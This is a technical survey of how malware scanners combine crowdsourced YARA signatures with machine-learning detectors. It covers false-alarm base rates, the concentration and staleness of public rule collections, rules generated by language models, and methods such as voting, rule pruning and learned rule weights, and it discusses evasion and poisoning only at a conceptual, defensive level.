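# Combining machine-learning malware detectors with crowdsourced signatures: robustness, evasion and poisoning

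## Signatures, learned detectors and the databases that feed them

Malware (malicious software) includes programs that steal passwords or encrypt files for ransom. Antivirus scanners recognise it in two main ways. The older is the signature (or rule), a written test, such as a byte pattern with some conditions attached, that marks any file that matches as malicious. The newer is the learned detector (or model), which trains on files labelled malicious or benign and then gives a file a maliciousness score. A combined detector bases its verdict on signatures and at least one learned detector.

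Signatures and learned detectors have complementary weaknesses. A signature is good at recognising malware that somebody has already seen, but malware authors release many variants of the same program, and a variant no longer matches if a few bytes that the signature depends on have changed. A learned detector can generalise to variants nobody has written a signature for, but it makes mistakes that are hard to predict.

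Few companies produce all of their own signatures and training data. Most also use signatures that volunteers and competitors have published, and train models on files that strangers uploaded. The training labels often come from other companies' scanners.

### One program's path through a scanner

Vendors keep their designs secret, so outsiders can only partly infer how a Windows malware scanner handles a downloaded program new to it. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as three stages, ordered by the computing resources they need, and presents a research system built on the same plan.

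The scanner checks the signatures first because this takes hundredths of a second. If any signature matches, the scanner labels the file malicious and stops. To prevent false alarms, scanners commonly also use an allowlist, a set of fingerprints (hashes) of programs known to be harmless. The new program matches neither the signatures nor the allowlist, so it moves on to the next stage.

A learned detector then performs static analysis, which examines the file without running it, and produces a score in a fraction of a second. Files with very high scores are classified as malicious and those with very low scores as benign. Only files with scores in between go to the last stage.

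That stage is dynamic analysis, which runs the program and observes its behavior, either in a sandbox (an isolated, instrumented environment) or in an emulator that imitates Windows. The scanner records which files the program touches and which servers it contacts, and another model scores the record. Some malware downloads its harmful part only after it starts, or unpacks it in memory, so a static model never examines that part. But a sandbox run takes several seconds and has a time limit. Some malware also detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful until the run ends, yet the verdict from this stage is final.

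Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024), in *SLIFER*, built another kind of pipeline, which stops at the first alarm but never clears a file early, so a benign program goes through every stage. Academic work tends to discard files that crash a stage. They instead passed such a file to the next stage and called it benign if no stage could read it, because this kept false alarms much lower with a modest drop in detection.

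Commercial products often split the work between the user's device and the vendor's servers. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) described a device that settled most cases locally, sent metadata about a suspicious file to the cloud in "relatively rare cases", and sent the file itself even less often. Microsoft says in its product documentation that its servers can scan a submitted file, run it in a sandbox ("detonation") and process it with machine-learning models.

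### What is in a rule

Most crowdsourced signatures, meaning signatures that volunteers, researchers or firms publish for anyone to use, are in a language called YARA. Here is an invented rule that recognises an imaginary and entirely harmless kitchen timer:

```
rule Pancake_Timer
{
    strings:
        $alarm = "Flip the pancake now"
        $menu  = "Maple or lemon?"
        $mark  = { 50 41 4E ?? 41 4B 45 }

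    condition:
        filesize < 2MB and $alarm and ($menu or $mark)
}
```

The strings section lists the patterns to look for. Two are ordinary text. The one in curly brackets is a sequence of bytes in hexadecimal, where the question marks stand for any byte, so it matches both "PANCAKE" and "PAN-AKE". The condition section defines what counts as a match, which in this rule is any file under two megabytes that contains the alarm text and at least one of the other two patterns.

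According to YARA's documentation, a rule must have a condition but doesn't need strings, so it can test file size alone, for example. Conditions can also count how often a string occurs or require it at a particular position in the file. By default, text must match exactly, including case. If the timer's author changed the message to "flip the pancake now", the rule would stop working unless its writer had added the modifier that ignores case.

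A signature rule returns only yes or no, with no threshold to adjust. If it misses too much malware or raises too many false alarms, the only options are to rewrite it or delete it.

### From a file to a score

A static model usually starts by turning the file into a list of numbers, its features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a large public benchmark for malware models, uses 2,568 numbers per file. Some count how often each byte value occurs, or measure how random the bytes look (compressed and encrypted content looks very random). Others come from the headers that tell Windows how to load the program, or from its digital certificate. Another 88 cover errors and warnings from reading the file's structure, because a lot of malware is malformed. MalConv, one of the models in SLIFER, has no separate feature step and takes the first megabyte of raw bytes as input.

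Joyce and colleagues trained a model made of decision trees. A tree is a chain of comparisons, such as whether the file's randomness exceeds some value, and each path through it ends in a number, positive if files that end up there tend to be malicious and negative if they tend to be benign. Adding up the numbers from all the trees gives a total $z$, and a standard formula squeezes that total into a score between 0 and 1:

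$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A total of 2.2, for example, gives a score of about 0.90. Whether 0.90 means "malicious" depends on the threshold, which is chosen by the developer rather than learned by the model. The scanner flags the file if the threshold is 0.80 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.95.

Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign files. The detection rate is the share of malicious files that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign files. A common way to set the threshold is to score a large collection of benign files and pick the value that only one in a hundred exceeds, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that setting, the model of Joyce and colleagues had a detection rate of 94.48% on files that first appeared in the twelve weeks after its training data ended.

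### Why 1% is a lot

The detector does well on the benchmark. The test set holds 303,000 malicious files and 303,000 benign ones, so about 286,000 alarms are right and about 3,000 are wrong. But people's computers don't have an even split of malicious and benign files.

*A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how common malware is on real devices. It uses data from tens of millions of Windows devices that ran one large vendor's antivirus engine. In one month at the end of 2021, the devices reported 686.5 million different files, and the engine flagged 1.9 million of them, or about 0.28%. Nobody knows how many were actually malicious. The table assumes that 0.28% of a million files are malicious and applies the benchmark's two rates.

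| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious files | 2,645 | 155 | 2,800 |
| Benign files | 9,972 | 987,228 | 997,200 |
| All files | 12,617 | 987,383 | 1,000,000 |

Roughly four in five alarms are now false, though the detector has not changed. The two sources cover different files and years, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. When nearly all files are benign, the small share flagged by mistake can outnumber the malware the detector catches. Each false alarm may block a program someone needs or take up an analyst's time.

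Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. In the table, that rate would leave fewer than a thousand false alarms, but it would require a stricter threshold, which would reduce detections below 2,645. Signatures and allowlists are attractive partly because they can classify some files without changing the model's threshold. But each extra component that can raise an alarm by itself may add false alarms.

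### What defenders share

Public rules are mostly on GitHub. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) found 8.4 million rules in the 1,853 repositories that GitHub classed as YARA in July 2025. Many are copies, because the researchers kept duplicated repositories to study how rules spread. Ten authors account for 80% of rule adoption. Quality varies a lot, but the rules are free to use, and the signature stage of SLIFER consists of about 2,700 of them from open repositories.

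Collections of samples are harder to share, for both legal and safety reasons. Joyce and colleagues believe VirusShare is the largest public collection. When they wrote, it offered more than 41 million malicious files and no benign ones. Their benchmark covers 3.2 million malicious and benign files but contains only features, labels and descriptions, so anyone who wants the files themselves has to download them from VirusTotal.

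VirusTotal is the best-known shared scanner, a service that runs many detectors on submitted files and shows their verdicts to others. It started in 2004 and now belongs to Google. Anyone can upload a file. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services inspect submissions, and the report gives each engine's label for the file. According to its *Crowdsourced YARA Rules*, when a volunteer's public YARA rule matches, the report also shows the rule's name and author, with a link to its source on GitHub. Users with access to VirusTotal's rule hub can then download the rule and run it in other security tools.

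VirusTotal's *Contributors* lists the big antivirus brands and marks two of the engines, from Acronis and SentinelOne, as "Static ML", meaning learned detectors of the kind above. Its YARA repositories come from security firms such as ESET and Elastic, Japan's computer emergency response centre, and individuals. Since 2023, VirusTotal has also included outside AI models. The first, from the Spanish firm Hispasec, gave verdicts on the small programs (macros) inside Office documents, and VirusTotal (2023) offered samples and metadata to others who wanted to train new tools.

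VirusTotal's users and contributors overlap heavily. Participating companies receive the scan results and use them to improve their products, and paying customers can access the uploaded files. The Register (2016) reported that some firms had been getting cheap security scanning by submitting their users' files to VirusTotal without contributing in return, and that VirusTotal then tightened its terms. Its access tiers still exclude security vendors that contribute no detections, while individual researchers get a basic service free (VirusTotal, 2025).

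Van Liebergen and colleagues counted about a million previously unseen files submitted each day in late 2021. About half of the submitted files had at least one detection, a far higher share of suspicious files than on ordinary computers, because people upload files that worry them.

Researchers also use antivirus verdicts to label training data. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five antivirus products without known business ties flagged it, and benign if none flagged it in a rescan at least thirty days after its first submission. They discarded the files in between. This is a sensible way to label millions of files that nobody could examine by hand, but it means a model can learn from the verdicts of other detectors, some of which also use machine learning.

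### Two kinds of attack

An attacker who wants to get malware past all this can work on the malware or on the defences.

Evasion means changing a malicious file so that an unchanged detector misses it but the file still works. Researchers call Windows malware modified in this way an "adversarial EXEmple", after the .exe file extension. The file format allows a program to carry extra content that has no effect when it runs, but that changes the features a model receives and may change whether a signature matches.

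Poisoning means corrupting the samples, labels or rules used to build a detector. The attacker may not need to change the malware itself. If enough misleading files get into a training set, the next version of the model can misclassify whole groups of files for every customer who installs it. An attacker could also aim to make scanners block a popular harmless program by adding a false signature that matches it.

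*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates evasion from poisoning in the same way. It covers AI systems, but the distinction applies fairly easily to written rules too. For example, a malware author can edit a file until a rule no longer matches, or someone can publish a bad rule and wait for others to copy it. Evasion requires only the ability to change one's own file, though knowing something about the detector helps, while poisoning requires getting material into a source that the defender trusts. Some of these sources accept uploads from anyone.

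A malicious file has more checks to evade when a detector combines thousands of public rules, a model and a sandbox than when it uses only one of them. But anyone can read the rules, and some of the model's training samples and labels came from outside sources. Does drawing on many sources make a detector harder to defeat, or does it give attackers more places to attack?

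## What public signatures catch and what they miss

One person can write a crowdsourced signature in an afternoon without approval, and anyone can then read, run or copy it.

A file hash is much narrower because it recognises only exact copies of a file; changing a single bit produces a different hash. A fuzzy hash, computed block by block, instead gives a percentage of similarity between two files. A vendor's private signature may be the same sort of test as a public one, but outsiders see only its verdicts. A threat-intelligence feed is a subscription to current information about attacks, such as the addresses of servers that malware contacts. Some feeds also deliver YARA rules, and their subscribers receive corrections that someone who copied a rule from GitHub three years ago does not.

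Lockett (2021), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of YARA Rules for Signature-Based Malware Detection and Classification*, tested hashes and public YARA rules on fifteen well-known older malware samples and fifteen that had only just appeared on VirusTotal. Exact hashes identified all fifteen older samples and none of the new ones. Fuzzy hashes identified five older samples and four new ones, and YARA rules identified twelve older samples and five new ones. Thirty files are far too few to estimate detection rates, but the drop from twelve to five is what one would expect, since people write these rules after studying a sample.

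Some of the matches weren't evidence of malware. One of Lockett's samples matched the rules IsPE32 and IsWindowsGUI, which indicate only that a file is a Windows program with a graphical interface. Public YARA collections mix descriptive rules like these with malware signatures, so a scanner that treats every match as an alarm will flag harmless programs.

### How large is the crowd?

The 8.4 million public rules that Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues collected from 1,853 GitHub repositories sound like the work of a very large community. To see how many were really different, the researchers computed a fuzzy hash of each rule's text and grouped rules that were at least 65% similar. That left about 94,400 distinct rules, or one for every 89 copies. (The paper puts the duplicated share at 89%, but its own totals imply almost 99%. Possibly somebody turned the ratio into a percentage.)

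The grouping is approximate, scoring 0.77 out of 1 on a test set of disguised copies and deceptive lookalikes. To limit computation, the researchers compared only rules whose fuzzy hashes began alike, so they may have missed some copies. Still, the true number would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion. A single repository, ContainSAGES, holds more than 2.4 million of the 8.4 million rules.

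Authorship is just as concentrated. The researchers credited each distinct rule to whoever first committed it to a repository, then counted how often it appeared elsewhere. The ten authors behind 80% of all adoption are only about 1.3% of those identified. A measure that ecologists and economists use for diversity converts such shares into an effective number of sources. If author $i$ has a share $p_i$ of adoption, it is

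$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Four authors with a quarter each give 4. If one of them has 97% and the others 1% each, the result is barely above 1. For the YARA rules, the published totals are enough to set a ceiling. The number is highest if the ten leading authors divide their 80% equally and the other 760 or so divide the remaining 20% equally:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{1}{10 \times 0.08^2 + 760 \times (0.2/760)^2} \approx 15.6$$

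Measured by adoption, the 1,853 repositories are equivalent to fewer than sixteen equal sources. The figure could be lower, because the ten probably don't have equal shares. It could also be higher, because Git records who uploaded a rule first, so someone who uploaded a collection of other people's rules may get credit for all of them.

Concentrated authorship needn't hurt coverage, since one prolific author can write thousands of rules for thousands of different programs. It matters when somebody treats matches as votes, because matches in five repositories may all reflect one person's judgement and repeat that person's mistakes. Concentration also gives an attacker a short list of accounts worth stealing. About 27% of the distinct rules exist in only one repository. Few people use these rules, though they may be the most independent part of the collection.

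### Old copies and fresh feeds

People share YARA rules mostly by copying files, so when a rule's author fixes a false alarm, the copies stay as they were. Software projects usually declare which outside packages they depend on, so they can pick up new versions, but a copied rule has no such link to the original.

Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues measured the time between a rule's first appearance and its arrival in each repository that copied it. The median was 1,525 days, a little over four years. This figure describes how old rules are when people copy them, more than how slowly anyone reacts. For example, if somebody creates a repository in 2024 and fills it the same day with rules from 2016, each rule counts as eight years late. Better evidence of neglect is that only 30.7% of the repositories had changed in the previous year, and the median repository had gone 782 days without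 a change.

Curated vendor feeds, such as that of the security firm ReversingLabs, had a measured lag of zero days, against an average of 3,021 days in ContainSAGES. The zero may partly reflect how lag is measured, since a firm that publishes its own rules has nothing to copy. Still, a defender who goes to the source can have a rule on the day it comes out, while an aggregator may offer the same rule years later, without the fixes.

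### Valid rules, false alarms

The researchers next tested the quality of the 14,595 rules that at least three repositories had adopted. A tool called yaraQA started each rule at 100 points and deducted points for faults such as missing descriptions, conditions that can never be true and inefficient patterns. The average score was 99.45.

Then they ran the rules on real files. The benign files came from fresh Windows installations and popular applications, and the malicious ones came from honeypots (decoy computers that attract attacks) and theZoo, the public collection that supplied Lockett's older samples. The number of files is unclear. The paper's abstract gives 4,026 malicious and 2,000 benign files, but its introduction gives 1,910 in total, and the method description gives no number.

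The uncertainty about the number of benign files makes little difference for the worst rules. The rule contentis_base64 raised 1,337 false alarms, which is about 67% of the benign files if there were 2,000 of them, and at least 70% if the smaller total is right. Another rule, which checks whether a program imports a standard Windows function, raised 372.

Both rules are valid YARA, but a syntax check can't show whether a rule's pattern is rare in harmless software. That requires testing the rule on harmless software. If the author of the pancake-timer rule deleted all its strings and kept only the size limit, the rule would still compile, and it would match every file under two megabytes. Base64 is a standard way to write binary data as text. Malware uses it to hide things, and ordinary programs use it for images and certificates. The Base64 rule's name suggests that its author wanted to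 label files containing Base64 and didn't intend a match to mean that a file is malicious. If so, the mistake was made by whoever added the rule to a set of malware signatures.

The Base64 rule was slow too, taking 45.7 seconds in the benchmark compared with 18 for the import rule. *YARA-X Rule Authoring*, a guide that the security firm Trail of Bits wrote for AI coding agents, partly explains why. YARA first searches for four-byte pieces of each pattern, and if those pieces are common, it has to check the full pattern again and again. In the data from Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues, slower rules tended to raise slightly fewer false alarms (a rank correlation of −0.154), even though the researchers recommend treating slowness as a strong sign of a bad rule.

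The rule SierraBravo_Two caught a lot of malware with no false alarms and took 17.5 seconds. It looks for specific program code in a particular section of a Windows file, which makes an accidental match unlikely. An analyst can also read such a rule and see exactly what triggered it, whereas a model's score of 0.90 doesn't show what led to it.

The benchmark is more informative about false alarms than about detection. It measured recall (the detection rate) for each rule separately. Recall was low, but a rule for one malware family will naturally miss most of a mixed collection. The owner of a scanner would instead want to know what share of the malware at least one rule caught.

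People who adopt a rule often can't test whether it works, because rules are easier to share than the malware they match. *Aray* (Valente, Júnior and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for generating files that meet a rule's conditions but have no malicious function. Of 416 public rules, 406 matched their generated files, after the researchers had fixed two failures found with the same rules. Scanning such a file can reveal that a scanner never loaded a rule or that an alert never arrived, but not whether the rule catches the intended malware or avoids matching other files.

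### Malware that few rules cover

Many public rules cover ransomware and trojans (malware disguised as something useful). Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues found far fewer for loaders, which get into a computer and then fetch other malware, and for stealers, which collect passwords and similar data. The shortage of loader rules matters because loaders often arrive before ransomware does.

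For fourteen malware families, the researchers also measured the time from public disclosure to the first public rule. Six of them show the range:

| Malware | Days to first public rule |
|---|---:|
| WannaCry | 0 |
| Sunburst | 2 |
| BlackCat | 79 |
| Emotet | 1,236 |
| AgentTesla | 1,476 |
| QakBot | 4,589 |

It is plausible that volunteers write rules for malware they have heard about. WannaCry and Sunburst were in the news around the world, while QakBot, a banking trojan that criminals later used as a loader, attracted much less attention. But the researchers chose the fourteen families for contrast, so the table can't be used to estimate a typical delay. They also dated rules by searching for the family's name in file names and commit messages, which would miss an earlier rule under another name. Part of the twelve-year delay for QakBot was unavoidable, because QakBot dates from the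 late 2000s, when hardly anyone shared YARA rules on GitHub.

A malware family without public rules may still have private ones, so the lack of public rules matters most to defenders who rely on free rules and to research systems that use them as a stand-in for a commercial scanner's signatures.

### Rules written by language models

Automation could fill some of these gaps. AutoYara, an older tool, finds byte sequences that are common in a malware family and rare in benign files, groups them, and writes rules that require a file to contain several sequences from a group. This depends on knowing which files belong to the family, which antivirus vendors often disagree about. *AutoPYara* (Ninan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on about 71,000 malicious files that an antivirus company had collected from customers in three countries, and found that AutoYara tended to split families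 into too few groups. The paper's own version uses past VirusTotal labels to estimate how varied a family is, and its rules covered up to 14 percentage points more of the malware.

Language models can also write rules based on what malicious code does. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write rules for malicious Python packages. Rules from a plain prompt caught 56.8% of the malware. Compiling each rule and returning any error message to the model for another try raised this to 84.3%, and further steps raised it to 91.8%. A set of 4,574 existing YARA rules caught 23.4%, but only 46 of them were written for this kind of malware.

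The YARA rules flagged about half of the legitimate packages, even though their precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.2%. The test had 1,633 malicious packages and only 500 legitimate ones. Catching 91.8% of the malware means about 1,500 correct alarms, so 85.2% precision implies about 260 false ones. The published accuracy of 81.4% is consistent with this estimate. The rules would need much more filtering before anyone could run them on a normal mix of packages. Of the 452 rules, 65 matched no malicious package.

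In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) filtered their rules much more strictly. They gave sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious files to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote 13,998 behavioral rules in the query language JQ rather than YARA. The researchers kept a rule only if it ran properly, matched the malware it came from and flagged none of 7,006 benign files. They rejected one rule that flagged programs for changing a computer's internet proxy settings because it matched 158 of the benign files. The filter left 8,648 rules, but many described the same behavior, and grouping them by name reduced them to 2,396 clusters and single rules.

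On files from the following twelve months, the surviving rules caught 94.2% of the malware, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, although they had flagged none of the benign files used for filtering. Changes in benign software may explain some of the false alarms, but sample size matters too. A rule that wrongly flags one benign file in 10,000 has about an even chance of flagging none in a test on 7,006 files. If 160 such rules pass the test and each is wrong about different files, together they flag 1.6% of benign files. A large rule set therefore needs a very large benign collection. *LLMDYara* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an Alibaba Cloud system in which a language model selects the features for YARA rules, used 2.3 million benign files. A rule with the same one-in-10,000 error rate would flag about 230 of them.

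Testing on more benign files won't reveal a rule that doesn't match its description. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts reviewed network-intrusion rules that a language model had written, and in one of the simpler scenarios they marked 70% as wrong or in need of changes. One rule was supposed to detect password guessing against SSH, a remote-login service, but it examined SMB, a file-sharing protocol. An analyst who received that alert would start by investigating the wrong service.

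A new rule may also be accurate but add nothing to the existing ones. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) account for this in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, where they score rules for detecting malicious email. Half of the score is the share of a rule's alerts that are correct, and the other half is the share that are correct and that no other rule raised. An exact copy of an existing rule can never score above one half. The researchers work for Sublime Security, whose rule-writing system they were testing. They concede that comparing the system with human analysts isn't entirely fair, because it starts from a single email while the analysts draw on a much broader collection.

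## Ways to combine rules and models

A malware scanner that uses both rules and a trained model needs a way to combine their results into one verdict. Even with the same rules and model, the choice of method can change how much malware gets through, how many harmless programs the scanner blocks and how long each file takes to scan.

### Flag a file if any part flags it

The simplest method is to call a file malicious if a rule matches it or if the model's score exceeds the threshold. Suppose the rules catch a share $d_1$ of all malware. They miss $1-d_1$, and the model catches a share $d_2$ of what they miss. The combined detection rate is

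$$D = d_1 + (1-d_1)\,d_2$$

False alarms add up in the same way. If the rules flag a share $f_1$ of benign files and the model flags a share $f_2$ of the rest, the combined false-alarm rate is

$$F = f_1 + (1-f_1)\,f_2$$

For an example with realistic rules, take the public YARA rules that Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, tested, which caught 23% of the malware and flagged 0.96% of the benign files. Assume that a model catches 90% of the malware the rules miss, and flags 0.5% of the benign files they leave alone. Then

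$$D = 0.23 + 0.77 \times 0.90 = 0.923$$

$$F = 0.0096 + 0.9904 \times 0.005 \approx 0.0146$$

The combination catches about 92.3% of malware, with a false-alarm rate of about 1.46%.

The formula needs the model's detection rate on malware that the rules missed, which can differ a lot from its rate on malware in general. If the rules and the model both detect the same easy files, the model's detection rate on the remaining malware will be lower than its published rate.

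### A floor under false alarms

A model's threshold normally lets its owner trade detections for fewer false alarms. In this combination, the threshold only affects $f_2$. Even if the model is so strict that it never flags anything, $F$ is still 0.96%, because the rules flag the same benign files as before.

The floor also matters when the acceptable false-positive rate is above 0.96%. With a limit of 1% for the whole system, the model could flag only 0.04% of the benign files that reach it, so it would have to be about twelve times stricter than in the example. A system that uses these rules cannot meet a limit of 0.1%, which many detection tasks need.

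In their 2025 test, Ponte and colleagues plotted detection against false alarms for every possible threshold and saw the floor on false alarms. The curve for a model alone starts near zero false alarms and rises. The combined systems' curve stayed flat until the false-alarm rate reached almost 1%, and the model's threshold made a difference only after that point.

Whether the rules are worth these false alarms depends on how rare malware is. The next table uses the earlier assumption that 2,800 of a million files are malicious, and a new one that the model performs equally well on files the rules flag and files they don't.

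| | Malware caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rules alone | 644 | 9,573 |
| Model alone | 2,520 | 4,986 |
| Either one | 2,584 | 14,511 |

Adding the rules to the model catches another 64 malicious files but raises about 9,500 more false alarms, or roughly 150 for each extra detection, which few scanner owners would accept. The real number of false alarms may be lower, because some of the benign files that the rules flagged were grayware (unwanted but not clearly malicious programs) or had detections from a few antivirus engines. Others, however, were ordinary Python installers.

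### Require a vote

Another way to reduce false alarms is to flag a file only if several detectors agree. This works badly with one set of rules and one model, because the rules catch at most 23% of malware and the combination can't catch more than they do. Voting makes more sense among detectors that each catch most malware.

An early example is *CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008), a University of Michigan proposal to move antivirus scanning from each computer to a central service that runs many engines at once. The researchers borrowed the idea from N-version programming, in which independent teams write the same critical software so that one team's mistake is less likely to make the whole system fail. Their service had ten commercial or free antivirus engines and two systems that ran files and recorded their behavior. A small program on each computer sent the service any executable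 it hadn't seen before and waited for a verdict.

The researchers tested the antivirus engines on 7,220 malicious files collected over a year. For files from the most recent week, they calculated the average detection rate over every possible combination of engines, counting a file as detected if any engine flagged it:

| Engines | Detection rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 59.6% |
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 3 | 84.8% |
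| 5 | 90.5% |
| 10 | 94.4% |

These averages also show why a product's general detection rate can't be used as $d_2$. One engine missed 40.4% of the files. A second engine caught about 45% of those, or 18 percentage points, even though its detection rate on all the files was 59.6%. The last engines in the table added very little, and the tenth caught only about 7% of the files the other nine had missed.

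The choice of engines mattered as much as the number. The best three together caught 93.6%, almost as much as all ten, while the worst three caught 69.1%. A weak engine could still help if it caught files the others missed. ClamAV, which is free, caught less than half of the recent malware alone, but it raised Avast's detection rate by 24.6 percentage points and Kaspersky's by only 2.3.

To study votes, Oberheide and colleagues collected twelve harmless files that at least one engine had flagged, including printer drivers and password-recovery tools. They then raised the number of engines that had to agree:

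| Engines that must agree | Malware detected | Harmless files still flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 97.7% | 12 |
| 2 | 96.3% | 5 |
| 3 | 95.2% | 2 |
| 4 | 93.9% | 0 |

Requiring four engines to flag a file cleared all twelve harmless files but lowered detection by 3.8 percentage points, missing about 270 more malicious files. The rule worked well because most of the malware set off at least four engines, while seven of the harmless files had set off only one. The table doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because the researchers chose the twelve files for having caused false alarms and didn't report how many harmless files the engines had scanned correctly.

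They also ran the service in campus computer labs for more than six months. Several engines flagged a supposed serial-number generator for the game Warcraft 3, which the antivirus program on the same computer had missed. Several engines also flagged PsExec, a remote-control tool popular with attackers, when a known network administrator was using it legitimately. A vote offers little protection against a mistake that several vendors make for the same reason.

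The service stored its verdicts, so it rarely had to run its dozen engines. In one month, 50 lab computers started programs more than 615,000 times, but only about 1,300 different programs were involved. The engines took 1.3 seconds on average to check a new file, and nearly all the other launches used a stored result. Licences were a more serious problem than speed, since most of the engines weren't free.

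CloudAV counted every engine's vote equally, but a vote can also give more weight to reliable contributors. A similar approach works for rules and is one of two ways to get below the false-alarm floor.

### Discard the rules that misfire

The other way is to remove bad rules before combining the rest with a model. Ponte and colleagues built OBELISK, their 2026 research system, by running public rules on 28,707 benign training files and discarding every rule that matched at least one file. This left 236 rules, whereas the group's earlier systems had used about 2,700.

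Some rules probably disappeared for reasons other than misfiring, such as matching nothing at all, so we can't conclude that nine in ten public rules misfire. In the 2025 test, the whole rule collection had flagged only about 1% of benign files. At that rate, it would flag fewer than 300 files in a set of this size, and it's hard to see how more than 2,000 rules could each have matched at least one of them.

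The surviving rules raised a negligible number of false alarms on new files and correctly classified about 13% of the test set. If nearly all of those files were malicious, the rules caught somewhat more than a quarter of the malware. The unpruned collection had caught 34% of almost the same malicious files. The comparison is rough, because the two studies took rules from slightly different sources and the later one left out files that the emulator couldn't process. But it suggests that a small part of a public collection makes most of the useful detections.

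Such a filter can still let through rules that very rarely match benign files. It is also crude, because it removes a rule that matched 500 malicious files and one benign one but could keep a rule that never matched anything.

### Let a model weight the rules

A gentler method keeps the imperfect rules but stops treating each match as a verdict. Each rule becomes a feature, with the value 1 if it matches the file and 0 if it doesn't. A linear model then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

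$$z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ indicates whether rule $j$ matched, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. Training sets the weights from examples of malicious and benign files. A rule that often matches benign files gets a small weight, so its match alone no longer raises an alarm, and the owner can once again reduce false alarms by raising the threshold.

The clearest measurement of the effect comes from web attacks. ModSecurity is an open-source firewall that protects websites by checking incoming requests against a public set of rules. Experts have given each rule a severity from 2 to 5, and the firewall blocks a request if the total severity of the rules it matches exceeds a threshold. *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris et al., 2024) replaced these severities with learned weights. It was trained on 40,000 requests and tested on 10,000, half of them harmless and half containing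 SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into the input of a website.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, ModSecurity's default selection of 20 rules caught 92.5% of the attacks. Turning on all the SQL injection rules lowered detection to 68.55%, because the additional rules matched so many harmless requests that the threshold had to rise. With learned weights, the full set caught about 99%. The paper describes this as an improvement of more than 45%, which is correct relative to 68.55% but overstates the practical gain, since a sensible administrator would have kept the default rules and gained only about seven points from the switch.

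Learned weights made no difference for the default 20 rules, which still caught 92.5%. Their benefit came entirely from making the noisier rules usable. One version of the model gave 18 rules a weight of zero, so the firewall could drop them without losing anything. Scano and colleagues also point out that some rules can get negative weights, so a match makes a request look more legitimate. This makes statistical sense but is awkward for security, because an attacker who learns of such a rule has a reason to trigger it.

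The test was probably easier than detecting attacks in real traffic. The researchers randomly split one collection of requests into training and test sets, and a single tool had generated some of the attacks, so the training data may have included attacks very similar to those in the test set.

### Taking malware rules apart

Many malware rules describe a single malware family, so a whole rule matches too few files for a model to learn much from it. In *Living off the Analyst*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore split the rules into smaller features. They collected public YARA rules from 22 GitHub repositories, turned each line of the strings section into a separate feature, and discarded the conditions. One ransomware rule became 20 features. In the pancake-timer rule, the alarm text, the menu text and the byte pattern would each become a feature, but the requirement that the alarm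 text appear with one of the other two would be lost.

This gave 19,627 fragments. The researchers didn't filter the rules for quality beforehand. They checked which fragments occurred in each file of EMBER 2018, the predecessor of the benchmark by Joyce and colleagues. EMBER 2018 has 600,000 training files and 200,000 later test files, half of them malicious. Individually, the fragments were poor detectors, with accuracies from 40% to 65%. Most were barely more accurate than guessing, which would achieve 50%, and some occurred more often in benign files than in malware.

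To find a useful subset, the researchers trained a linear model with a penalty known as the Lasso. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w,x_i,y_i) + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

The first part measures how badly the weights $w$ classify the $n$ training files, where $x_i$ lists the fragments in file $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. The second part adds a penalty for every nonzero weight. A fragment keeps its weight only if it improves the classification by more than the penalty it adds, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer fragments. Choosing the fragments with the best individual accuracy worked less well, because several of them may identify the same files.

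The selected fragments then served as inputs to a model made of decision trees, which was more accurate than the linear one. A tree can check for one fragment and then for another, so it can recover some of the combinations that were lost when the rules' conditions were dropped. It may also find new combinations that are better than the original rules at separating malware from benign files in general.

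With fragments alone, the model reached about 95% accuracy. A model with the 2,381 standard EMBER features reached 96.6%, and adding fragments raised this further, though the gain levelled off at about 300 fragments. Gupta and colleagues tried selecting fragments with and without information about what the standard features already covered. The results were similar, though ignoring the standard features was occasionally slightly worse.

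Their main result is a relative improvement of 1.8%, which would raise a value of 80% to 81.4%, for example. The exact measure is unclear. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but the experiments report the area under the detection curve for false-alarm rates below 0.01, which is 1%. The difference matters because the test set has 100,000 benign files. A rate of 1% allows a thousand false alarms, but 0.01% allows only ten, so a handful of odd files could change the result.

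Some of the fragments that survived occurred in ten or fewer of the training files, and others in nearly all 600,000. One came from a signature for malware seen in 2015 but was still useful on files from 2018. Another occurs in programs that check whether they are running in a virtual machine, which malware does to avoid analysis and ordinary software does for compatibility.

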